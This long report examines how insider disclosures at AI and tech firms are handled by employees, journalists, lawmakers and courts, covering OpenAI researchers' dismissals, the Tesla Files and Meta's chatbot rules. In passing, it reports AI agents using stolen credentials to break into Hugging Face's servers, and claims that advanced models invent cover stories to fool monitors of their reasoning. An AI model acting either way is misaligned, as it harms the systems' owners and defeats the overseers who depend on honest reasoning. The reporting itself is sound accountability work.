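The October 29 letter, led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas, contained eleven sets of questions. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, it asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissing them. It also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. The letter urged Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

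The letter's questions presupposed part of the answer. It expressed concern that OpenAI had dismissed "apparent whistleblowers" for sharing information with an outside safety group. The researchers say they leaked nothing and were doing their jobs. If so, they may have been treated unfairly without having been whistleblowers.

A letter from individual members of Congress has no legal force, so OpenAI could answer selectively or not at all. In August it had replied to an earlier letter from Representative Casar without the logs he had asked for, and Casar's office (2026) called that response insufficient. The reply also left out the two employees' warnings about unmonitored tests, an omission the lawmakers complained about in October.

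OpenAI has a reasonable excuse for saying little in public, because employers seldom publish disciplinary findings about named people and could be sued for defamation if a finding were wrong. The three could largely remove that excuse by agreeing in writing to let OpenAI release its findings about them.

### The case for confidentiality

OpenAI has a better case for strict rules than it has made in its short statements. Its own staff have complained about weak security, and an engineer was arrested over alleged bugging, so the company can't assume that every unexplained contact between an employee and an outsider is harmless, even when the employee is well liked and the outsider means well.

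A few details of a model's design can also be valuable. A rival that learns which of several approaches worked may save months of failed experiments. Leaking such details can harm safety as well as profits. If the Astra technique improves performance but makes models harder to monitor, every competitor can learn from an article about it that this tradeoff is possible.

The records of a safety incident can be sensitive too. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers, and logs of an attack like that could contain working passwords, other companies' data or users' conversations. An outside evaluator may need to see these logs, but its staff can mishandle them too.

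Internal debate also needs some privacy. An engineer is more likely to tell a meeting that a launch is reckless if she doesn't expect to read her remark in a newspaper. Executives who expect leaks may stop writing things down, which would leave later investigators fewer emails and meeting notes to examine. Wang's access to an executive's inbox was a problem for this reason, even if the IT department was entirely to blame.

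I find the argument about dangerous information most persuasive. Safety researchers need to see successful attacks, tests of how much a model helps with biological weapons, and unfixed flaws. A company can show them this material only if it trusts them not to pass it on. If it lost that trust, it would probably show the material to fewer people, leaving fewer who might notice that something is wrong.

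### The chilling effect

These are good reasons to have and enforce rules, but none of them requires rules that staff can't understand. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct that seemed normal last month now leads to sudden dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". A cautious employee who doesn't know what is forbidden will also avoid some things that are allowed. She may stop making authorised calls to an evaluator or asking an outside expert a general question that reveals nothing.

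It is hard to tell how far this has happened, because nobody can count the concerns that people keep to themselves and the main witnesses are three people with a grievance. Complaints about silence at OpenAI also predate the dismissals. In Fortune (2024), Kokotajlo described a chilling effect at the company and said that nearly half the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months.

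Some of the evidence supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerates disagreement. The researchers' letter says that 394 OpenAI employees signed the July petition asking the government to support deliberately pacing AI development, and it doesn't allege that the company punished any of them for signing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly expressed much the same worry about monitorability as Korbak and Balesni. So the three were probably not dismissed merely for holding their views. But signing a petition is much safer than giving an evaluator the details it needs to do its work, and a company could welcome petitions while still punishing employees who share those details.

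In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) accuses OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissing people for doing so. The timing was awkward, since only two days earlier OpenAI's president had signed an accord that included a promise to work with outside evaluators. But a promise to give evaluators access doesn't allow each employee to decide what evaluators may see. The article also appeared before the reports about Greenblatt, which complicated the case.

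The dismissals could make leaks more common and leave OpenAI with less control over its secrets. Korbak dealt with METR under his own name, as part of his job, while the source of The Information's article remained anonymous and may still work at OpenAI. Other employees might conclude that an anonymous message to a reporter is safer than an open conversation with an evaluator.

In their letter, the researchers ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A useful policy would name the approved organisations, say what staff may show them and through which channels, and set a short deadline for someone to decide doubtful cases. This would also protect OpenAI, which could enforce the policy without having to argue about what people thought the norms were.

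### Proving why someone was dismissed

A court would first ask whether the employee had made a protected disclosure. Korbak and Balesni could have trouble showing this, because neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 lists METR or Greenblatt as a permitted recipient. They would have a stronger case if they relied on what they told managers or executives inside OpenAI. Even then, a proposal for an agreement between companies is not obviously a report of a danger or a breach of law. A company can unfairly dismiss someone for making an argument about strategy without breaking any whistleblower statute.

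If an employee made a protected disclosure, the burden of proof matters a great deal, because employers rarely write down that they are punishing someone for it. The California Supreme Court confirmed in 2022 that section 1102.5 claims follow the same two steps as SB 53, with the heavier burden on the employer. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an employee suing under Sarbanes-Oxley must prove that the report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer meant to retaliate.

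These rules matter most when both sides may be partly right. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in early 2026 after she opposed its plans for erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from a campaign group, adds that she had warned that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were too weak. If she had made a protected report that contributed to her dismissal, OpenAI would need to prove that it would have dismissed her over the discrimination complaint alone, not just that somebody had complained.

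Timing is usually the first evidence an employee offers. A dismissal soon after a report looks suspicious, and in California it may trigger SB 497's 90-day presumption. Timing can't settle the October case, because the leak and the researchers' campaign were about the same subject. OpenAI can say that it began an inquiry after the September article and acted on the results, and the researchers can reply that it acted while they were pressing for limits on the kind of model it was building. Emails from August would be more useful if they showed that executives were already complaining about the three researchers before anything leaked.

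Courts also compare the punishment with how the employer treated other people. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, so it can argue that it has treated such cases severely for years. But both men had also worked on safety, and Aschenbrenner disputed the reason, saying he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. According to his account in *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, he had sent the board a memo criticising the company's security and was told he would have kept his job without it. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

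A better comparison would include employees outside the safety teams. If a product manager discussed unreleased features with a friend at another company and received only a warning, Balesni's dismissal would look harsh. Wang's lawyer would want to know how many other employees had kept access to an inbox they no longer needed, and what happened to them. Outsiders cannot find this out, but an employee who sues can demand the records in discovery.

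The written policy may matter most. OpenAI would have a strong defence if a rule clearly forbade what Korbak did and he had received it beforehand. That defence would be much weaker if OpenAI wrote the rule afterwards, or if managers had watched him break it for months without objecting. Courts are also suspicious of employers who change their explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over METR, but the company has not given that reason in public. He heard it only in conversation, so he would have to persuade a court that somebody said it.

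### What insiders can do to protect themselves

Lawyers who represent whistleblowers almost always advise people to get legal advice before they disclose anything. Even one call to a reporter may forfeit legal protection, and a lawyer can first work out which statute applies. The lawyer should know whistleblower law, because a general employment lawyer may never have handled a report to the SEC. Using a personal device and account to contact the lawyer is safest, since employers can often read messages on their own systems.

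People often take too many documents. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), a woman suing her employer for discrimination gave her lawyers confidential files that didn't support her claim, partly to jog her memory. The employer dismissed her, and a federal appeals court ruled that handing over the files was not protected. The court considered how she obtained the documents, whom she gave them to, what they contained, why she handed them over, the company's policy, and whether she could have preserved the evidence another way. The decision does not bind California courts, but these questions are useful to anyone about to copy a file. An employee who came across a document in her normal work and shows her lawyer only the relevant pages can answer them far more easily than one who searched folders she had no reason to open.

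She should also avoid destroying anything. Once a dispute looks likely, deleting messages can damage her case, and a court may assume that they were unhelpful to her. The same applies to messages an app deletes automatically, so she should ask her lawyer whether to turn off automatic deletion.

If the company asks to look at her phone, she can ask for a written request that states the reason, and for time to call her lawyer. She could be fired if she refuses outright, but agreeing on the spot may reveal her conversations with the lawyer. After a dismissal, she can ask for the reasons in writing. The company may decline, but any answer will make it harder to give a different reason later.

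An employee shouldn't sign an exit agreement on the day she receives it. Many agreements offer severance pay in return for waiving legal claims, and they may include a non-disparagement clause. She may decide that the money is worth it, especially if she has a family or needs a new employer to sponsor her visa, but she should understand what she is giving up. A lawyer can often negotiate for more time and ask for a clause stating that she may still report to government agencies.

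Legal help can be expensive, but some organisations offer it free or at low cost. Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit law firm, represented Frances Haugen. The Government Accountability Project represents whistleblowers from government and companies, and The Signals Network helps with legal, psychological and safety support. Before telling any of them the details, an insider should ask whether a lawyer will handle the conversation and whether legal privilege covers it, because an adviser who isn't a lawyer may have to repeat in court what the insider said.

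## How reporters check and publish internal material

Reporters who receive a leaked document usually can't ask the employees who could explain it. They have to work out whether it is genuine, what the company used it for and whom it could hurt, often before the company knows they have it.

### Terms of anonymity

The source and the reporter should agree on terms before the source shares anything, because a reporter has no duty to keep a statement confidential if the source asks only after making it. "On the record" means the reporter may quote the source by name. "On background" usually means the reporter may use the words but must identify the source with a vaguer description, such as "a former engineer". "Off the record" usually means the reporter may not publish the words at all. Journalists disagree about the details, so the source should spell out which description is acceptable and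 whether the reporter may show the document to the company.

Sources may also want to ask whether an editor has approved a reporter's promise of confidentiality. Editors at two Minnesota newspapers overruled their reporters and named a campaign adviser the reporters had promised to keep confidential. He lost his job the same day. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not stop him from suing over the broken promise.

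Under its published standards, the Associated Press accepts anonymous material only if it is information rather than opinion or speculation, is vital to the story, is unavailable on the record, and comes from a reliable source in a position to know. An editor must know who the source is, and the story must explain why the source wanted anonymity.

Some sources won't tell the reporter who they are. In November 2022, the first of several insiders contacted Handelsblatt, a German business newspaper, about the carmaker Tesla and sent a few files to illustrate his complaint. He did not believe he could resolve the matter inside the company, according to *Zu gefährlich für die Straße* (Bender, Dörner and colleagues, 2023). He and the other informants at first withheld their names and used only encrypted chat programs. The reporters arranged a meeting in December, and their article omits its location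 and exact dates.

### Protecting the source

Checking a document can expose the person who supplied it. In 2017, The Intercept, a news site, showed the US government a copy of a leaked National Security Agency report to find out whether it was real. Creases in the copy suggested that someone had printed it and carried it out by hand. The agency found that six people had printed the report, and that one of them, the contractor Reality Winner, had emailed The Intercept from her work computer. A court sentenced her to more than five years in prison.

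An AI company can quickly search for the source of a leak, since its systems may record everyone who has opened a file. It can also give each recipient a copy with slightly different wording, so that a leaked copy can be traced to the person who received it. Careful reporters therefore often describe a document or quote short passages instead of publishing it. Readers then have to trust the reporter's selection, as they did with Meta's chatbot rulebook.

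### Is it genuine?

The informants gave Handelsblatt about 100 gigabytes of data, which became known as the Tesla Files. Many of the files concerned Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. According to Air Mail's *Hell on Wheels*, the newspaper's team at first thought a deepfake was more plausible than such a valuable company leaving its secrets open to staff.

The reporters tested the files in several ways. At the two-day December meeting, insiders searched Tesla's systems in front of them without being blocked or asked for authorisation. The reporters then contacted dozens of customers and employees in several countries, who all confirmed the details about themselves. One former manager looked up his old salary and found the figure in the files correct to the cent.

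Handelsblatt also asked the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology to examine 23,398 files. Its experts found no evidence, including traces of manipulation, that the data came from anywhere other than Tesla or its surroundings. But they could not rule out a professional forgery because nobody had preserved the data forensically. Electrive's *Data leaked appears to show Tesla Autopilot malfunctions* (2023) nevertheless reported that the institute had "confirmed" the data's authenticity.

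The salary check was good evidence that the personnel tables were real, but weaker evidence for everything else, because a forger could mix a few false documents in with thousands of genuine ones. The reporters were right to ask customers about the accidents as well, since their main story depended on those records. Tesla removed most of the remaining doubt that August, when it notified Maine officials of a leak affecting more than 75,000 employees. According to Axios' *Tesla says insiders leaked employees' data* (2023), the company blamed two former employees who had given the data to Handelsblatt.

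### Draft, adopted rule or old version?

After authenticating a document, a reporter still has to establish its date and the stage of development it describes. In June 2023, Handelsblatt wrote about a report listing leaks, noise and poor braking in Tesla's Cybertruck, a pickup truck that was not yet on sale. The article said the report was dated January 25, 2022, and described an early "alpha" prototype. Without those facts, readers might have thought the truck was about to go on sale with these faults. The reporters also asked a former chief engineer at another carmaker whether such problems were normal a year before planned production, and he thought the body's lack of stiffness was unusual for that stage.

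Reporters may also need to check what the labels in a file mean. Tesla used one code for complaints in which a customer *claimed* the car had accelerated unintentionally. The record proves that the customer complained, but the driver may have pressed the wrong pedal.

Reuters took similar care in its 2025 stories on fraudulent advertising at Meta, and The Pulitzer Prizes also reprint those stories. The reporters generally gave the date and type of the document behind a claim, such as a "February document" or a "planning document". They also stated what the documents did not show. One late 2024 document linked a pause in work against Chinese scam advertisements to "follow-up from Zuck", and Reuters wrote that it could not learn what Zuckerberg had done.

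### Checking against the world outside

Reporters can test some internal claims directly. A Meta employee circulated a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints. Reuters looked up five accounts named in one report and found two still active more than six months later. Five accounts are too few to estimate how often Meta failed to act, but the two active ones show that an internal warning did not always lead to removal.

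Reporters can check a leaked report about an AI product by repeating the test it describes. The result is most useful if they can use the same version of the model, because the company may have fixed the fault or introduced a new one since.

### The company's reply

The Associated Press requires its reporters to make significant efforts to reach anyone a story portrays negatively and to give them a reasonable time to answer. Handelsblatt sent Tesla 65 questions about two weeks before publication. Tesla's lawyer answered none of them, but demanded a copy of the data and the deletion of all other copies. He wrote that the company suspected a "disgruntled former employee" who had misused his access as a service technician. The letter helped to authenticate the files, because a company that thought them fake would have had little reason to accuse a technician of stealing them.

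A company's reply can also correct the story. Reuters reported an internal projection that about 10% of Meta's 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta's spokesman called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to provide a better figure.

When reporters ask a company about an internal document, the company may start looking for the source, give its own version to a friendlier outlet, or change the document, as Meta did. Reporters can reduce these risks by describing the passages they plan to use without sending a copy.

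The wording of a "no comment" can indicate how much time a company had to respond. Tesla had two weeks and chose not to. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI "did not immediately respond" to questions about a researcher's resignation, but the story was about posts he had published less than two days earlier, so the companies may have had little time to answer.

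### What to leave out

The Tesla Files contained salaries, home addresses and customers' bank details. Handelsblatt told Tesla that it did not intend to publish the personal data. Handelsblatt also had a presentation that showed how Tesla assembled a battery module, in forty steps with diagrams. Its article mentions the presentation as evidence that Tesla guarded its secrets poorly, but doesn't give the steps.

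A reporter covering AI faces the same choice with a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. She can describe what the model produced and give the company the prompt without publishing the prompt's exact wording. Readers then can't check the result themselves, so she should have an outside expert repeat it and should name the expert if possible.

### What a large cache supports

A cache of documents can show whether a company did the same thing for years, while a single authenticated document mainly shows what it wrote on one occasion. In the Tesla Files, each technical review of a customer's complaint carried an instruction in bold type to pass information to the customer only verbally, if at all. One such note might have come from a nervous employee, but its repetition suggests a company practice. Customers separately told Handelsblatt that Tesla avoided writing to them.

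The files also contained more than 2,400 complaints of unintended acceleration, more than 1,500 reports of braking problems and over 1,000 crashes, dating from 2015 to March 2022. Tesla delivered about 2.6 million cars with Autopilot software in that period, or roughly 1,100 cars for every acceleration complaint. The true rate of incidents could be higher or lower because some drivers never complain, others blame the car for their own mistakes, and nobody outside Tesla knew whether the informants had copied every complaint. The data could not show whether Autopilot was more dangerous than a rival's system or an unaided driver.

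They are much better evidence that Tesla knew customers were reporting these problems. A 2018 presentation in the files put unintended braking and acceleration in the most serious category and described them as a direct risk to customers' safety that came without warning.

A large leak can look more complete than it is. *Tesla 100 GB Data Bomb Turned Over To Handelsblatt* (CleanTechnica, 2023) translates an editor's note describing a cache with 1,388 PDF documents and 1,015 spreadsheets, which a team of twelve studied for six months. Even so, the cache held only what a few people could access and chose to copy.

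### What unnamed staff support

Interviews can reveal disagreements that nobody has written down. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, attributed this account to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

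Two dozen people are unlikely to have invented the same dispute, but they may not be representative of the companies' thousands of employees, since worried employees are probably more willing to talk to a reporter. Axios gave no number for "many employees", and some of its sources on the debate worked outside the two companies. Several sources may also have heard the story from the same colleague, in which case they would count as one source for it.

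Much of what the sources said was opinion, including a fear that executives would choose profits over safety. Under the Associated Press's test, that would be weak grounds for anonymity, although it is still informative that many staff share the fear. An outside evaluator with access to the models could test the more specific claim that advanced models sometimes invent a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring their reasoning.

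Mills also cited public statements in which Sam Altman promoted his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits and Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and pointed to a delay in training a recent model. These replies support the report's claim that both companies were taking the problem seriously, but not its claims about what executives would do under commercial pressure.

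### What a named witness supports

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Because he used his own name, others could examine his experience and motives. In an Axios interview the next day, Mills (2026) reported that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and had left two months before any of his shares vested. He still held equity in OpenAI.

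He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would force companies to cut corners in the future. His account therefore offers little evidence of past misconduct at Anthropic, but he is more credible on other matters because he volunteered a fact that helped the company.

On October 5, Coxon testified voluntarily to the New York City Council. Gioino (2026) reported in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* that Coxon predicted people would probably lose control of AI on the current path. Coxon also said that AI now writes most of the companies' code and that people "do not check it that carefully anymore". The prediction is a judgement that people with no inside knowledge can dispute. The statement about code describes something he could have seen at work, and the companies could answer it with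 their review records.

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger still worked there, so he had more to lose by agreeing. His support makes it hard to dismiss Coxon as a lone malcontent, but both experts could be making the same mistake.

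Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, gave the council an account that was easier to check, because emails could confirm or refute almost every part of it. He said he had sent DeepMind's chief executive 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures for a Pentagon deal, and that Google signed the deal while two policy executives were still evaluating them. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that company representatives at the same hearing said they were focused on safety. An OpenAI representative, asked to quantify the risk of catastrophe, said she didn't know and that even 1% would be unacceptable.

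| Evidence | Supports best | Supports poorly | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| One authenticated document | What the company wrote or permitted at a given time | How often anything happened | Was it in force, and who approved it? |
| A large cache | Repeated practices, and what the company knew over several years | Rates, if nobody knows what is missing | Who chose the files, and from which systems? |
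| Unnamed staff | Undocumented disputes and the mood inside a company | Exact facts that only one person saw | How many saw it themselves? |
| A named witness | What that person saw and did | Predictions, and events elsewhere in the company | Was the witness there, and what do the emails show? |

### How it goes wrong

A quotation can lose its context between an article and its headline. Fortune ran the Associated Press story about Coxon under a headline on what he "saw in 3 years of working at the lab", but according to the article, the three years covered his work at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Readers can catch many such errors by comparing the headline with the full sentence it came from, then looking for the document's date and for words such as "projected", "draft" or "alleged". They can also reasonably wonder about the rest of the sentence when an article quotes only three or four words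 of a rule.

It is also easy to mistake examples for common behaviour. Bender and colleagues mention a public Tesla presentation about training Autopilot with 14,000 videos of cars braking because of a parked car. They conclude that there had been more than 14,000 "phantom" braking incidents of this kind. The description they quote doesn't establish that the braking was needless in every video, and some drivers may have been right to stop. Readers should look for the total from which the examples came and for a comparison. The same article attributes 273 crashes involving driver assistance to Tesla, 90 to Honda and 10 to Subaru. It fairly adds that Tesla had the most such cars on American roads. (It also gives the total for all manufacturers as 367, which is less than the sum of those three.)

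Sources may have a grievance or something to sell. Handelsblatt quoted Dan O'Dowd, a fierce critic of Autopilot, and disclosed that his software company was more or less a competitor of Tesla. It also quoted Martin Eberhard, a Tesla founder, and explained that Elon Musk had pushed him out. Such disclosures help readers judge how much a claim depends on its source. Eberhard's view that the cars were dangerous depends more on trust in his judgement than the complaint tables do, because customers confirmed the tables. When a story describes a critic only as an "industry expert", it is worth checking who employs them.

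Details that expose a source are harder for outsiders to notice than for insiders, because outsiders don't know how many people had the information. A photograph of an original page, the exact time of a small meeting, or an unusual job title can all identify someone. The source can tell the reporter before publication which facts only a few colleagues knew. Readers who think they recognise the source can help by not posting the name online.

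A reader can judge whether a story helps misuse by asking whether she could repeat the attack using only what the story contains. A newsroom doesn't need to print a chatbot's instructions for a weapon to report that the chatbot gave them. If it does print them, or the full prompt that produced them, it should have a reason, such as proof that the company has already fixed the flaw.

### The reporter's legal position

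In the US, a reporter can often publish material that someone else obtained illegally. The main case is *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). An unknown person recorded a mobile phone call between two teachers' union officials during a pay dispute and left the tape in a local opponent's mailbox. The opponent gave it to the radio host Frederick Vopper, who broadcast it. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the wiretapping law could not be used to punish Vopper for the broadcast, because he had played no part in the recording, had obtained the tape lawfully, and the subject was of public concern.

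The ruling is narrower than journalists sometimes suggest. Two of the six justices stressed that the officials had discussed damaging people's homes, and the majority left open whether the same rule would apply to trade secrets. A newspaper would therefore have a stronger legal defense for publishing a company's rules on chatbots and children than for publishing the design of an unreleased model. Even so, courts are very reluctant to block publication in advance. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Lane* (1999), a federal judge refused to stop a website from publishing Ford's internal documents, although Ford had evidence that publishing them violated trade secret law.

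The reporter must also take no part in obtaining the material. Receiving a file that an employee has already copied is much safer legally than telling her which folders to search or helping her get past a password. *Bartnicki* does not protect the reporter against a libel claim if the story is false.

Shield laws, which vary by state, let reporters refuse to identify their sources. In California, a reporter can't be held in contempt for refusing, and in *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006) an appeals court stopped Apple from using subpoenas to find out who had leaked details of an unreleased product to news websites. The protection is weaker in federal court. The Supreme Court held in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) that the First Amendment does not excuse reporters from testifying to a grand jury. The House passed the PRESS Act, which would have created a federal shield law, in January 2024, but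 the Senate did not.

Shield laws don't stop a company from searching its own records, so it may identify the source without asking the reporter. The source can't rely on *Bartnicki* because she took the material herself, and most American whistleblower laws don't protect what she tells the press. Handelsblatt published its stories despite Tesla's threats, but Tesla sued the two former employees it held responsible. It had their electronic devices seized and obtained court orders that barred the two from using or sharing the data.

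## What legislators, prosecutors and courts do with the documents

Unlike newspapers, some public officials can order a company to change its internal rules, pay a fine or hand over more records. They can use a published document to work out what to ask for. Reuters reported on Meta's chatbot rules on August 14, 2025, and the first official demand for more records came the next day.

### The senators' letters

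Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chairs the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Hawley (2025) announced an investigation and asked for records by September 19. He requested every draft and final version of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", along with the policies that came before and after it. He also asked for reviews of the risks to minors, incident logs, anything senior leaders had received about those risks, and drafts of what Meta had told the public and regulators. He wanted the "decision trail" for any changes to the rules, including who made them, when and why.

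When senators wrote to Meta after The Wall Street Journal's tests in April, nobody had yet published the rulebook's title, so they could only ask in general terms how Meta made its decisions. Hawley could ask for the document by name, which made it harder for Meta to reply with a statement about its commitment to safety. He requested every version, which could also show when the passage on romantic conversation with children first appeared and who had worked on it, details missing from Reuters' evidence.

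Hawley told Meta to preserve all relevant records, including text messages and personal devices used for work. Companies routinely delete old messages, but destroying them to obstruct an investigation can be a crime.

Meta missed the September 19 deadline. Later that month it told Business Insider that it had fixed a technical problem and delivered a first batch of documents, and that it would send more. Meta risked little by being late because the request came in a letter from a subcommittee chairman, not a subpoena. The public doesn't automatically see what a company sends to Congress, and people learned more about the history of Meta's rules from a lawsuit.

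The Democratic senator Edward Markey wrote to Zuckerberg on September 8, urging Meta to bar minors from its chatbots. He also asked whether the staff who red-team the chatbots could see the rulebook. Markey had first called for Meta to keep minors off them in September 2023. Meta replied a month later but, by his account, ignored his question about whether it had studied the chatbots' social and emotional effects on younger users. The leak came almost two years after his first request and gave him a much better argument for repeating it.

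### Attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

State attorneys general have more power over companies than individual senators. They can investigate and sue under state consumer protection laws, and most can demand documents before suing. On August 25, 2025, 44 of them wrote to Meta and ten other companies, citing the Reuters and Journal stories. They warned that the companies would "answer for it" if they knowingly harmed children (Cole, 2025, *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*).

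Internal documents interest prosecutors partly because a company's own rules can show that a harmful reply was not an accident, which matters when a law uses the word "knowingly".

Besides the leak, the attorneys general cited lawsuits against Character.AI, a chatbot company, including one over a child's suicide, according to Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'*. In December, more than 40 attorneys general pressed Meta, Microsoft and others again, citing chatbot conversations that had ended in violence, according to *State AGs Call For AI Chatbot Safeguards* (Field, 2025).

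The FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots on September 11, 2025, ordering Meta, OpenAI, Character.AI's developer and several other companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. It used Section 6(b), which lets it compel answers from companies without accusing them of anything. Section 6(b) studies can take years. The FTC began a similar one on social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

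The FTC opened its inquiry four weeks after the Reuters stories and about two weeks after the parents of a California teenager sued OpenAI over his suicide. Either event could have prompted the FTC to act, or it may already have been preparing the orders.

### Bills and laws

In October 2025, Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. Hawley had been investigating Meta's rules for two months by then, so the leak probably contributed to the bill. But in September his subcommittee had also heard from parents whose children had died after using other companies' chatbots.

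It is clearer that the leak did not inspire California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that the governor signed the same month. Its sponsors introduced the bill in January 2025, before either the Reuters or the Journal story, though the leak may have won it some votes.

SB 243 also fits the Meta case imperfectly. When a company knows that a user is a minor, the law requires it to take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Meta's rulebook permitted "romantic or sensual" conversation, much of which might not be explicit enough to break this rule.

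### Discovery in New Mexico v. Meta

The lawsuit that exposed Meta's internal debate was filed long before the leak. In 2023, investigators from New Mexico's Department of Justice created a social media profile for a fictional 13-year-old, and adults soon sent it large numbers of images and solicitations. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta that December.

Gioino (2026) explains in *Meta's threat to quit New Mexico* that the state accused Meta of misleading the public about safety, enabling child exploitation through its design choices, and making its apps addictive to young users. The state relied on consumer protection law because the federal Section 230 has long shielded platforms from liability for what their users post. Meta argued that Section 230 protected it anyway, but the court let the case continue. That decision mattered for obtaining documents as well as for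 the verdict, because a plaintiff whose case is dismissed early may get little or no discovery.

In discovery, each side sends the other written requests for documents. The company's lawyers search its systems for them, hold back confidential legal advice and hand over the rest. A court order usually keeps sensitive material confidential at first. The public sees it only if someone uses it in an open hearing or attaches it to a filing that the court doesn't seal. A company can ask the judge to excuse it from producing relevant documents, but if it loses and still refuses, the judge can punish it.

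On January 26, 2026, a filing with internal emails and messages about Meta's chatbots became public. The main ones date from January to March 2024, shortly after New Mexico sued the company. Torrez can hardly have had the chatbots in mind when he filed his complaint, because Meta released them in early 2024, but discovery can cover later events if they are relevant. Meta's staff were thus still writing frankly about risks to children a few weeks after the state had sued over them.

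### The warnings and Zuckerberg's position

Some staff objections concerned adult users. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to market a product that created under-18 romantic characters for adults. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block such characters because they sexualised minors. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) quotes both.

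Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, feared that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions. He asked whether Meta really wanted to be known for that and predicted an "inevitable societal backlash".

Zuckerberg's position is harder to establish, because the filing included no messages that he wrote. One employee wrote in February 2024 that he thought companions should not have sexually explicit conversations with "at least younger teens", and that adults should not have romantic interactions with characters under 18. According to a summary of a February 20 meeting, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex. In March, two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls and that staff were working on romantic chatbots that users under 18 could use.

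The evidence on parental controls is the most indirect. An employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a way to turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision". Those leaders may have been reporting a decision by Zuckerberg, or they may have used his name to end an argument. A memo from Zuckerberg or his sworn testimony would be much stronger evidence.

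Meta's spokesman Andy Stone accused the state of cherry-picking and said that even the documents it chose showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users and that adults should not be able to create romantic characters under 18. Stone was right about the February message, and the emails do not prove that Zuckerberg wanted chatbots to have explicit conversations with young children.

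But his reply doesn't address the parental controls or romantic conversations that aren't explicit. Zuckerberg's reported position didn't rule out such conversations, and Meta's rulebook later permitted them with children of any age. The emails therefore make the rulebook look less like an isolated mistake, although none of the emails Reuters described shows anyone drafting or approving its wording.

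The product also didn't reliably reflect the position Stone cited. In April 2025, more than a year later, the Journal found that adults could still have romantic conversations with bots that played high-school students. Meta may have failed to carry out Zuckerberg's instruction, or its safeguards may not have worked.

### Teenagers lose access to AI characters

The week before the emails became public, Meta announced that it was suspending teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version with parental controls was ready. Markey got only part of what he wanted, because the suspension did not cover Meta AI.

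The prospect of the emails' publication explains Meta's pause better than the public reaction does, since the emails came out too late for that reaction to have caused it. Meta had handed over the emails itself, so it knew what they contained, and the trial was due to begin in February. A company in that position would much rather tell a jury that it has already withdrawn the product. Meta gave a different reason, telling Engadget that the pause followed from its promise in October to give parents more control. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* notes that Meta was now developing the controls that Zuckerberg had allegedly rejected.

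In July 2026, Meta said it would alert parents if a teenager's conversations with its AI suggested a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). By October, parents could see the topics their children had asked about in the Meta AI app, but not the conversations themselves (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026). This gives teenagers some privacy, but a parent who sees only a general topic might miss the kind of exchange that the old rulebook allowed.

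### The New Mexico verdict and order

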